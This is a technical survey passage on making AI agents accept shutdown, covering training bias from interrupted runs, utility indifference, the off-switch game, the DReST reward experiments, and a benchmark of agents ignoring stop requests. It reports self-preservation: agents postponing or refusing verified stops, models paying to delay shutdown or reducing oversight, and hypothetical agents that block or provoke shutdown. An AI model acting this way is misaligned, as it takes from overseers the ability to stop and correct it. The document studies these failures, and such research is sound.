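Orseau and Armstrong point out that developers can train an agent without interruptions and then make the finished policy interruptible, and that the problem arises when the agent keeps learning. Stopping a deployed model doesn't change its weights, but interruptions could bias later training if developers used records of real sessions, in which users interrupt fairly often.

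### Scoring an interrupted run

How a developer scores stopped runs determines which bias the agent learns. Take the agent from the earlier example that sometimes posts progress notes. In a group of eight runs, four have notes and four are silent, and without interruptions 80% of either kind would succeed. People stop two of the four runs with notes. The table compares four ways of handling the stopped runs, first if people stop runs regardless of how they are going, and then if they stop the ones that are going badly, including every run that would have failed. Each number is the total amount by which runs with notes beat the group average, minus the same total for silent runs, counting only runs that update the model. A negative number means that training discourages notes. (This leaves out the rescaling that GRPO applies.)

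| Treatment of the two stopped runs | Stops unrelated to success | Stops catch the failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Exclude them from the update but count them as zero in the average | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Drop them entirely | 0 | +0.5 |
| Give them the score they would have earned | 0 | 0 |

Scoring stopped runs as zero discourages notes, whether people stop runs at random or stop the failing ones. Dropping stopped runs from training works if people stop runs at random. If they stop the failing ones, dropping those runs makes training favour notes, because the only runs with notes that remain are successful.

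*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a clearer example of the same failure. An agent chooses between two actions whose true values, with a discount factor of 0.9, are 0.45 and 0.30. Some episodes that begin with the worse action pass through a state where people always interrupt, and the developer deletes those episodes. The remaining episodes make the worse action appear to be worth 0.60, so the agent learns to prefer it and is interrupted more often than it was before the deletion.

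This doesn't contradict El Mhamdi and colleagues, who discard only the interrupted steps and keep the ones before them. GRPO can't easily do the same because it gives a whole run a single score. In principle, giving extra weight to uninterrupted runs would help make up for the missing ones. But the developer would need to know how likely people were to stop each run, and if people always stop a certain kind of run, there are none of that kind left to weight. This is the same exploration problem that keeps θ below 1.

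The same choice arises when a run hits a limit on turns, time or tokens. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained coding agents with limits of 150 turns, 5,400 seconds and 108,000 tokens of context. In later tests, the agent trained by reinforcement learning most often ran for 120 to 140 turns, while the version before reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier. With so many runs close to the limit, how unfinished runs are treated could affect a large share of the training data.

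*ScienceIDE* and *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trained web-research agents, exclude cut-off runs from the update but count them in the group average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* explains that this keeps cut-off runs from destabilising training while still letting them affect the comparison. As the table shows, this method weakens the bias against whatever leads to a cut-off but doesn't remove it.

That bias may be useful when the budget will also apply in deployment, since developers want the agent to finish in time. *Long-MDR* (2026), another project on research agents, deliberately penalises unsuccessful runs that hit the cap. It also rewards correct answers reached without the environment having to inject an instruction to use a particular tool. That bonus seems harmless there, but a similar bonus for runs in which no person had to step in would directly reward the agent for avoiding intervention.

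Estimating the missing reward is standard practice in other areas of reinforcement learning. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for training environments, distinguishes *termination*, when the task is over, from *truncation*, when the run is cut off but could have continued. The learning algorithm counts future reward as zero after a termination, but uses an estimate of the last state's value after a truncation. For example, a racing agent should plan for an exact number of laps if the race ends there, but drive as if the race would continue if the training run merely ran out of time. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for running these calculations on graphics processors, makes the same distinction, using zero after a termination and a supplied value after a truncation.

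Recording a truncation as a termination can also make Q-learning learn the wrong policy. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a Q-learning agent on a small grid failed to learn the best policy for unlimited time when the training code treated the time limit as a termination. The paper also applies the correction to PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that estimates values.

A language-model agent would need another source for the estimate, such as a second model that judges how likely a half-finished migration was to succeed. But the second model's errors would become biases. In the notes example, when people stop the failing runs, the stopped runs have only a 60% chance of success. A judge that gave them the usual 80% would make notes look better than they are. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. A harness with good checkpoints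 could do something close to this by restoring a copy of the stopped run in a sandbox, letting it finish, and using its test results as the score. This would take extra computing time and work only for tasks that don't depend on outside systems or people.

Each of these corrections needs a record of why the run ended. A run that finished, one that ran out of budget and one that a person stopped can all leave the same half-migrated codebase, and a training program that scores runs only by their failed tests will give all three the same score.

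## Designs meant to make agents accept shutdown

Safe interruptibility leaves open how to make an agent accept a stop it foresees. Several researchers have tried to remove the motive for resisting by changing the agent's goals. Most of these designs exist only as mathematics. Perez judges that engineering work on resistance has made real progress but "stopped short of a robust solution".

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to cause it. Any sub-agents or successors it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal. Thornley's later list has the same requirements except the one about sub-agents.

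Soares and colleagues want a design in which the agent never has an incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button. They reject the approach of penalising these behaviours, arguing that if a toaster burns the bread, it isn't sensible to add a cooling element that fights the heating coil. A penalised agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty doesn't cover.

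### Utility indifference

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Soares and colleagues start with two such functions, U_N, which describes the ordinary task, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. The agent should follow U_S if someone presses the shutdown button and U_N otherwise. The hard part is putting the two functions on a common scale.

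Suppose the migrating agent's normal work is worth 10, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the button. The agent could put effort into preventing the press, which lowers the value of its work to 9. It could also misbehave to provoke a press, which lowers the value of its work to 4 and raises the chance of a press to 90%. The table gives the agent's expected utility for different values of shutdown.

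| Value of shutdown | Work normally | Prevent the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 45.4 |
| Corrected for each action | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

If shutdown is worth too little to the agent, it prevents the button press, and if shutdown is worth too much, it provokes one. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. A fixed value of 10 would work in this example, but the value of carrying on changes during a run. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins a lottery has a lot to lose from being shut down.

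Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong devised, therefore adds a correcting term that depends on the agent's first action, a₁. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If someone does, it gets U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

E is the expected value. The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. A press therefore leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged, whatever it did beforehand, as in the last row of the table.

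This design guarantees three behaviors. After a press, the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, because f is already fixed and can't affect the choice. Before a press, the agent will not accept any loss, however small, to change the chance of one. It also works on its task exactly as an ordinary U_N agent would if that agent believed nobody would press the button.

The correcting term f makes up for everything the agent would lose in a shutdown, so the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists as its first requirement that the agent should want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself. The corrected agent doesn't. Suppose it needs a background job and can connect the job to the stop signal, but doing so lowers the value of its work from 10 to 9.9. With the connection, shutdown is worth 2. Without it, shutdown is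 worth −100 because the job would keep running. The correcting term is 7.9 in the first case and 110 in the second, so the totals after a press are 9.9 and 10, and the agent leaves the job unconnected. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery and won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines respond to a shutdown.

The agent may also try to "manage the news". In the paper's second example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N without a press is 10. The correcting term gives the agent the same amount after a press, so it builds the arm. A coding agent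 of this kind would have a reason to arrange for someone to stop it whenever its tests failed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage in those cases so that people would press it.

Soares and colleagues think the second problem may be fixable if the agent reasons about what its actions cause instead of what they are evidence for. The first problem seems harder to fix, because compensating the agent for its losses is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids the first problem, but the agent still acts as if it held false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

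They also note that nobody has written down U_S for a realistic agent. An agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people by dropping control of its machinery at once, but taking the building down could require it to keep running for days. Utility indifference requires a definition of a safe state but doesn't provide one.

### Agents that want shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2025), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept the imbalance in the second row of the table and try to use it. They propose making shutdown the agent's final goal and useful work the means of reaching it. For example, the developers might switch the agent off once the migration passes its tests. Such an agent has little reason to gather power or stay running. If it escaped its developers' control, the quickest way to reach its goal would be to turn itself off. Conitzer (2026) also examines agents of this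 kind.

Giving an agent the goal of being shut down produces useful work only if that work is the agent's easiest route to shutdown. If the agent can switch itself off, it will do so before starting. If only people can switch it off, it may delete a codebase it was asked to migrate because that gets it shut down sooner. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They add that an agent that wants to stay off might try to prevent anyone from ever turning it back on, and could do serious harm in the process.

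Both objections become more serious as the agent becomes more capable, because a capable agent has more ways to provoke people. A weaker tendency in the same direction may still be useful. Thorstad drops the requirement that agents never cause a stop request, since it isn't obviously bad for an agent to encourage people to shut it down when its own actions would lead to a catastrophe. An agent that reports a dangerous mistake and suggests a halt would break Soares and colleagues' third requirement, but most operators would probably welcome the report.

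### Strict priority for the stop command

Utility indifference and shutdown-seeking both measure shutdown and the task on one scale. Benavoli and colleagues (2025) propose giving the stop command strict priority instead. The agent ranks its options first by how well they respect the stop command and considers the task only to break ties. This is also called lexical priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

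Giving the shutdown command strict priority differs from giving it a very large weight. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000 points, an agent that expects to gain 1,001 from finishing its task will disobey. Under strict priority, no gain on the task is large enough to make it disobey. This guarantee doesn't depend on estimating how much the agent might someday stand to gain. Thornley worried that training agents to dislike interfering with the button would depend on such an estimate.

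Strict priority causes difficulties when outcomes are uncertain, because two plans almost never have exactly the same chance of respecting a stop. Suppose the migrating agent has a 99.999% chance of obeying any stop command if it does the migration, and a 99.9999% chance if it only tests its own stop mechanism. Under strict priority, the agent picks the second plan, and then a third with even more testing. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else could use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it can shut down.

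Developers could tell the agent to treat small differences in the reliability of the stop as ties, for example any difference below 0.1 percentage points. But over a long task, a hundred steps could each stay below that threshold by reducing the reliability by 0.09 points, and together reduce it by 9 points.

If the top rule requires only that the agent obey the commands it receives, the agent can satisfy it by preventing commands from arriving. The rule therefore also has to cover interference with commands, which requires developers to list kinds of interference, the approach that Soares and colleagues rejected. A narrow version may still be worth having in a harness. A program that checks for a stop signal before every tool call gives the signal strict priority over the task, regardless of the model's preferences.

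### The off-switch game

*The off-switch game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that wants whatever its user wants but doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as information about its goal. In the game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to allow it or switch the agent off.

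Suppose an agent is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to the user. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the user always judges correctly, deferring to the user is worth 2 on average, because the user allows the action when it is worth +4 and blocks it when it is worth −6. The agent therefore defers without needing a special term in its utility function.

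The result depends on how sure the agent is and how often the person is wrong. In the table, the person's error rate is the same for good and bad actions.

| Agent's confidence that the action is worth +4 | Act at once | Defer, no errors | Defer, 20% errors | Defer, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.76 | 1.92 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 3.16 | 2.35 |

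An agent never loses by deferring to a person who never errs. An agent that is 50% sure its action is good still gains by deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time, but at a 40% error rate it does no better than by switching off. For an agent that is 90% sure, deferring is better than acting at once only if the person errs less than about 14% of the time. At 99% confidence, that limit falls to about 1.5%.

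In the same example, the agent is 90% sure and the person errs 20% of the time. If the person tries to switch the agent off, its confidence falls to about 69%, but the action is still worth about +0.9 in expectation, so the agent would carry on if it could. This benefits the user on average if the agent's confidence is justified, but an agent that misunderstood the user's wishes would be just as sure.

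Thorstad defends this approach by arguing that people can signal how strongly they object, and that a strong objection should make the agent take rare disasters more seriously. In the example, suppose people send an emphatic stop after 80% of the bad actions but only 2% of the good ones. An emphatic stop would then reduce the agent's confidence that the action is good from 90% to about 18%, and the action would be worth about −4.2. This works only if people reserve emphatic stops for serious cases. An ordinary cancellation would have less effect.

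*Off-switching not guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why such an agent might not defer. It might not value learning more before it acts, and even if it did, it might not expect the person's decision to reveal what the person prefers.

Thornley and colleagues object that the agent must already have the goal of satisfying its user, which seems to require solving the larger problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Soares and colleagues describe a case where uncertainty does not help. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off. It does not doubt the mistaken goal itself, so people's objections give it no reason to stop.

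### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's proposal gives up completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or ranks them exactly equal. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the time until the agent shuts down. Such an agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

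A migrating agent of this kind would prefer converting 60 files to converting 40 before a shutdown at two o'clock, and 150 files to 100 before a shutdown at five. But it would have no preference between 60 files by two o'clock and 150 by five. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses that option over the other, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

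Having no preference between two runs is different from ranking them equal. If an agent ranked them equal, one extra file in either run would settle the choice. An agent with no preference keeps choosing at random even if one run improves slightly, so its ranking of long runs does not commit it to a ranking of short ones. Thornley's Second Theorem therefore does not apply to it.

In practice, agents rarely choose between certain outcomes. Each available action usually leaves some chance of an early stop and some chance of a late one. Thornley and colleagues argue that Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), together with some other conditions that advanced agents would probably meet, leads to neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability from one trajectory length to another.

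For example, suppose the agent is choosing between these two actions:

- Leaving the stop alone gives a 50% chance of a short run worth 4 and a 50% chance of a long run worth 10.
- Delaying the stop gives a 10% chance of a short run worth 3 and a 90% chance of a long run worth 9.

An agent that maximises expected value delays the stop, because delaying is worth 8.4 and leaving the stop alone is worth 7. A neutral agent ignores the probabilities of a short or long run and compares the two actions at each length. It leaves the stop alone, because that is better in both a short run (4 against 3) and a long run (10 against 9). *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. That person could still plan ahead and work hard, but wouldn't pay for safety equipment.

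Neutrality discourages an agent from avoiding a stop only when doing so requires it to give something up. If the agent can continue after a stop message without giving anything up, neutrality gives it no reason to either continue or stop. An agent that receives its stop requests as text would therefore need separate training to obey them.

### The DReST reward

Ordinary training teaches an agent to prefer whichever run length earns the most reward. To avoid this, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). They tested it in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The delay usually brings a more valuable coin within reach.

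The agent plays the same board many times in a row. Each time, its reward for a coin of value c is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

Here, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length.

The fraction c/m makes rewards comparable across run lengths. A coin worth 2 earns the full reward in a short run if it is the best coin the agent could reach in the time, and so does a coin worth 4 in a long run. The other factor lowers the reward for any length the agent has chosen more than its share of the time and raises it for any length chosen less. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and three of the agent's four runs so far were long. In the fifth run, the factor is 0.9 for another long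 run and about 1.11 for a short one.

The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't take turns between the lengths. The best it can do is choose at random each time and then collect as much as it can in a run of that length. Over 32 runs with λ = 0.9, an agent that always picks the long run and collects the best coin earns about 15.9 in total, while one that flips a fair coin earns about 32.7. Thornley and colleagues prove that whenever there is more than one run in the series, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest possible scores on two measures:

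- *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, using Shannon entropy. With two lengths, it runs from 0, if the agent always makes the same choice, to 1, if it chooses each half the time.
- *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run.

### Experiments on small agents

Thornley and colleagues first trained very simple agents, whose policies were tables, each on a single board. These agents learned to be useful and neutral without needing many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward. Since each agent saw only one board, the experiment showed that training could produce this behavior but not that it would carry over to a new situation.

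Cullen and colleagues tested this by training neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million moves each. They trained on 976 boards of up to 5×5 squares and tested on 200 boards with different designs. The table gives average scores on the test boards.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
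| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time and the other 21% would get a neutrality score of 0.75. That is far from an even split, but the ordinary agents nearly always chose the same length on a given board. The DReST agents were also more useful on the test boards, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training boards, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those boards.

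PPO and A2C are both policy-gradient methods, like GRPO, so DReST fits current training better than the safely interruptible algorithms. But the agent must attempt the same task many times (32 in these experiments) without remembering earlier attempts. DReST also requires an estimate of m, the best possible result for each length, although Thornley and colleagues note that a rough estimate is enough. Calculating m is easy on a board of 25 squares but much harder for a codebase.

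### Experiments on language models

Cullen and colleagues also tried DReST on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, by turning the boards into multiple-choice questions. On 1,000 test questions, the model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and it never chose an inferior option. A copy trained with the ordinary reward chose the best long run every time. They also gave both models 100 questions in which they could influence a human overseer and so reduce oversight. The ordinary copy did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the DReST model.

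A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a larger experiment with two bigger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 2,048 questions from 40 kinds of task. Each question offered short and long runs, with a good and a bad option for each length. The test questions used other kinds of task. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs 99.5% of its probability and Llama gave them 79%. After training, Qwen gave them 49% and Llama 50%, and both models gave the bad options almost no probability.

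The more informative test used 500 questions of a type the models had not seen in training. In each question, the model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. This trade always raised its expected score, but a neutral agent would never make it, because the choice has the same structure as the example of the two actions above.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before → after | Questions where paying was the likeliest choice, before → after |
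|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, whereas more randomness alone would have moved them towards it. So they seem to have learned something more general than choosing at random between run lengths, but they are still some way from neutral. If the trained Qwen picks its answers according to these probabilities, it would give something up to delay its shutdown about three times in ten.

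Three further sets of 200 questions tested whether the models had learned the intended rule or avoided anything that affected shutdown. Qwen mostly followed the rule. It favoured delaying the shutdown when that improved its score at every length, was close to indifferent when the delay didn't change its score, and leaned slightly against the delay when it lowered its score. Llama became reluctant to delay the shutdown even when that improved its score at every length. An agent with Llama's habit might avoid a useful step, such as asking for a longer time limit, because the step would also keep it running.

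These models answered single multiple-choice questions, with no tools and no work in progress, rather than running as agents, and the researchers measured the probability of each answer. The questions also stated the losses and probabilities as numbers, which a coding agent would have to estimate. The experiments show that fine-tuning can change how a language model trades its running time against its score, and that the change carries over to a related kind of question. They don't show whether the change would last through hours of work on a real task, or through further training that rewards finishing.

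### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse, a loss often called a safety tax. In his example, a run lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, giving the agent time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins the longer run offers. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because that score compares each run only with others of the same length.

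He compares a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument against paying taxes. The argument is that you will either go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off keeping the money, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The agent similarly ignores that its actions affect how long it will run.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one. They reply that an agent that always chose the longer run would have a preference about run length, and that an advanced agent with such a preference might resist shutdown. They also expect neutral agents to work well in realistic settings, where the agent would plan like an ordinary one that treats its chances of shutdown as fixed, but they haven't yet tested this. For a coding agent, the loss of usefulness from neutrality probably depends on how often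 useful work involves extending the run. Setting a time limit before the run starts would remove some of those cases, because no extension would be available.

Thornley and colleagues want POST as a backstop, so that an agent that has learned the wrong goal still won't resist a stop. That is useful only if training teaches POST more reliably than the right goal, which is also uncertain. Thornley expects it to, because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward accurately, and because the condition is simple enough to generalise. Llama's overgeneralisation is a reason for caution, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test Thornley's prediction.

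Sub-agents are a weak point for POST too. In the discussion of the later experiments, one of the researchers concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about them, since an agent would create sub-agents whenever that looked like a good move for every possible run length. The researcher adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't use up resources to hide what it was doing, so people could notice and step in. But a coding agent may hand work to programs that are neither copies of it nor neutral.

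### What developers' written rules ask of their models

No developer is known to train its main models with any of these designs. OpenAI and Anthropic instead publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists self-preservation and evading shutdown among the aims a model must not adopt as goals of its own. For autonomous work, it also requires an agreed scope that includes a time or condition at which the model must stop unless the user renews approval. Such a rule suits long runs because the agent has to stop even if nobody is watching.

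In the constitution published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the appropriate people to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause or to stop an action, Claude should comply and voice any disagreement instead of ignoring the request or working against it. Anthropic reasons that stopping is rarely harmful in itself and that the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. The constitution generally ranks this kind of safety above Claude's other values, but as a matter of overall judgement rather than the strict priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose.

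These rules resemble the trained dislike of interference that Thornley doubted. Written rules have one advantage over his examples, because a language model can apply a general principle to kinds of interference that never came up in training. No theorem settles whether it does so reliably, so that has to be tested.

A model also needs to check that a shutdown request really comes from its developer, because otherwise anyone could stop it by claiming to be the developer. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify a request's signature, but failed to stop in 23% of cases when the request arrived as plain text.

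## Testing whether language-model agents stop when told to

A developer can require its models to stop when told, but only a test can measure how often they do so partway through a task. Interrupting live agents is slow, and two runs of the same task soon diverge, so each interruption comes in a different situation. Biyani and colleagues avoided these problems by interrupting recordings of runs, a method they call ShutdownMod.

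### Stop requests inserted into recorded runs

A trajectory is text, so a model can continue a recorded one from any message. Biyani and colleagues cut each recorded trajectory at a chosen message, added a stop request, and noted what the model did next. For example, if they cut the 200-message codebase migration at message 90, the model would see 90 messages of edits and test results followed by the stop request. The harness blocked any further commands the model issued.

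The recordings covered 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from Terminal-Bench 2 and 50 real developer sessions from SWE-chat. On the two benchmarks, each model continued a recording of its own work. In the developer sessions, all the models continued the same recordings through Claude Code, whichever model had originally done the work. Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording gave 63,000 trials.

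The model's instructions listed four possible replies to a stop request: stopping, postponing the stop, refusing it, or asking the harness to check the request's signature. A model that asked for the check received the result and could then reply once more. Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or kept issuing commands for the task. They counted an empty or garbled reply separately, as no decision.

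Each of the six requests gave a different reason for stopping, or none. The table shows the share of non-compliant replies to each, averaged over the seven models.

| Request | What it told the agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stop | Stop now and do not continue | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Manager's halt | A human overseer wants an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
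| Production incident | A live system is down and needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | A scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Cancellation | The team has cancelled the task and won't use the changes | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Token budget | The agent has used 95% of its token budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

Only the cancellation message ranks the same everywhere, so a developer who tests a single wording could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the others. For example, the manager's halt looks almost perfectly safe in the developer sessions, but a polite "stop now" failed about seven times as often there.

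### Results by model

Overall rates of non-compliance are low (0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions), but the rates for individual models vary widely.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
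| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

A good result on one kind of task didn't guarantee a good result on another. On the command-line tasks, Qwen failed to comply 13 times as often as on the software bugs, and it failed to comply with 27% of the production-incident requests. In the developer sessions, it complied with almost all of the manager's halts but failed to comply with 18% of the direct stops. Each rate of zero comes from about 3,000 trials, but those trials reuse the same 50 sessions and six messages, so they don't rule out a noticeable rate in other conditions.

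Some of the failures in the developer sessions were probably slips. In about 46% of the non-compliant replies to a direct order to stop, the agent accepted the order in words but used the command for postponing. Someone reading such a reply would think the agent had agreed to stop, but a harness that acted on the command would leave it running.

The non-compliance rate also understates how often agents failed to stop, because it leaves out replies that contained no decision. On Terminal-Bench 2, the models stopped after 90.3% of requests, although the non-compliance rate suggests 96.4%. DeepSeek stopped after only 71.5%, and Fable 5 stopped after 93.9% despite having no non-compliant replies. A reply with no decision is a milder failure than a refusal, because a harness can ask again, and some of these agents may have meant to stop. The stop rate is still the better guide for an operator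 who needs the first request to work.

Only 17% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench used the commands for postponing or refusing, compared with 71% in the developer sessions. Most of the rest contained another task command. A monitor that looks only for refusals would miss most of the benchmark cases, so it also needs to check what the agent does after the request.

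The timing of the request had opposite effects on Qwen and DeepSeek. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of the run to 2.9% in the last, mainly because it called the request suspicious less often. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1% to between 9% and 12% in the second half. The average of the two peaks slightly in the middle of the run, which matches neither model's trend.

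### Checking who sent the request

Qwen's early suspicion isn't unreasonable in itself, because an agent reads web pages, files and messages from strangers, and any of them could contain an order to stop. So Biyani and colleagues gave the agents a way to check whether such an order was genuine.

The check uses a digital signature, which is made and verified with a pair of matching keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the request, an identifier for the task and the time. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches that content, but only the private key can produce it. If someone changes a word of the request or attaches the signature to another task, the check fails.

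Before the interruption, the agent receives a fingerprint in its instructions, a short code derived from the public key. When the agent asks for a check, the harness tests the signature outside the agent's own tools and returns the result with the fingerprint, which the agent can compare with the one in its instructions. A reply in which the model itself writes "signature verified" doesn't count as a result.

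Checking was optional, and the models did it at very different rates. Fable 5 obtained a result in 83% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained one in only 7% to 23% of trials but stopped at least 98% of the time in every dataset, so it usually stopped without one.

Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant replies in the developer sessions, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Agents in the developer sessions obtained a result from a check in about 74% of all trials, so most replies there, compliant or not, followed a check. Comparing non-compliance rates with and without a successful check is more useful than looking at the 61% alone, and both rates can be calculated from the published percentages.

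| Dataset | Non-compliance after a successful check | Non-compliance without one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| Developer sessions | 1.1% | 2.0% |

In all three datasets, agents that had confirmed a request were less likely to resist it. This doesn't prove that checking made them more compliant, because the agents chose whether to check, and those already inclined to stop may be more willing to do so. The gap was largest for Qwen, whose non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 was 1.8% after a successful check and 28.7% otherwise. On that benchmark, Qwen often called requests suspicious without using the tool that would have shown whether they were genuine.

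The remaining cases are the clearest failures in the study, because doubt about the sender can't explain them. In the developer sessions, about four in five of these agents postponed the stop. They usually had a reason, such as finished work that they hadn't submitted, but a verified order to stop immediately doesn't allow delay for such reasons.

### Requests without a signature

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the two benchmarks using a plain-text request with no named operator and no way to check it. They tested each model at one position for every combination of task and request, which made 300 trials per model on each benchmark.

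Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 appeared to rise from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, because a reply without a decision is scored as non-compliant in the plain-text runs but not in the signed runs. The share of requests after which the agent did not stop, for whatever reason, can be compared across the two kinds of run, and the table gives it for Terminal-Bench 2.

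| Model | Did not stop, signed request | Did not stop, plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |

After the correction, six of the seven models still stopped less reliably when requests were in plain text. Fable 5, which complied well when it could check the request, failed to stop about four times as often when it couldn't. By contrast, DeepSeek stopped far more reliably without the protocol, perhaps because the extra reply format confused it. The difference was smaller on SWE-bench, where the models stopped after 97% of signed requests and 93% of plain ones.

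Comparing runs with and without signed stop requests doesn't isolate the effect of the signature, because the signed runs also included the name of a trusted operator, an explanation of how to answer a stop request, and a line in each request describing it as signed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 3.7% to 0.3% in the signed runs, although it checked the signature in only 7% of trials. For that model, the explanation or the added line probably caused most of the improvement. A developer might get much of the benefit by telling the agent in advance that stop requests can arrive and how to respond to them.

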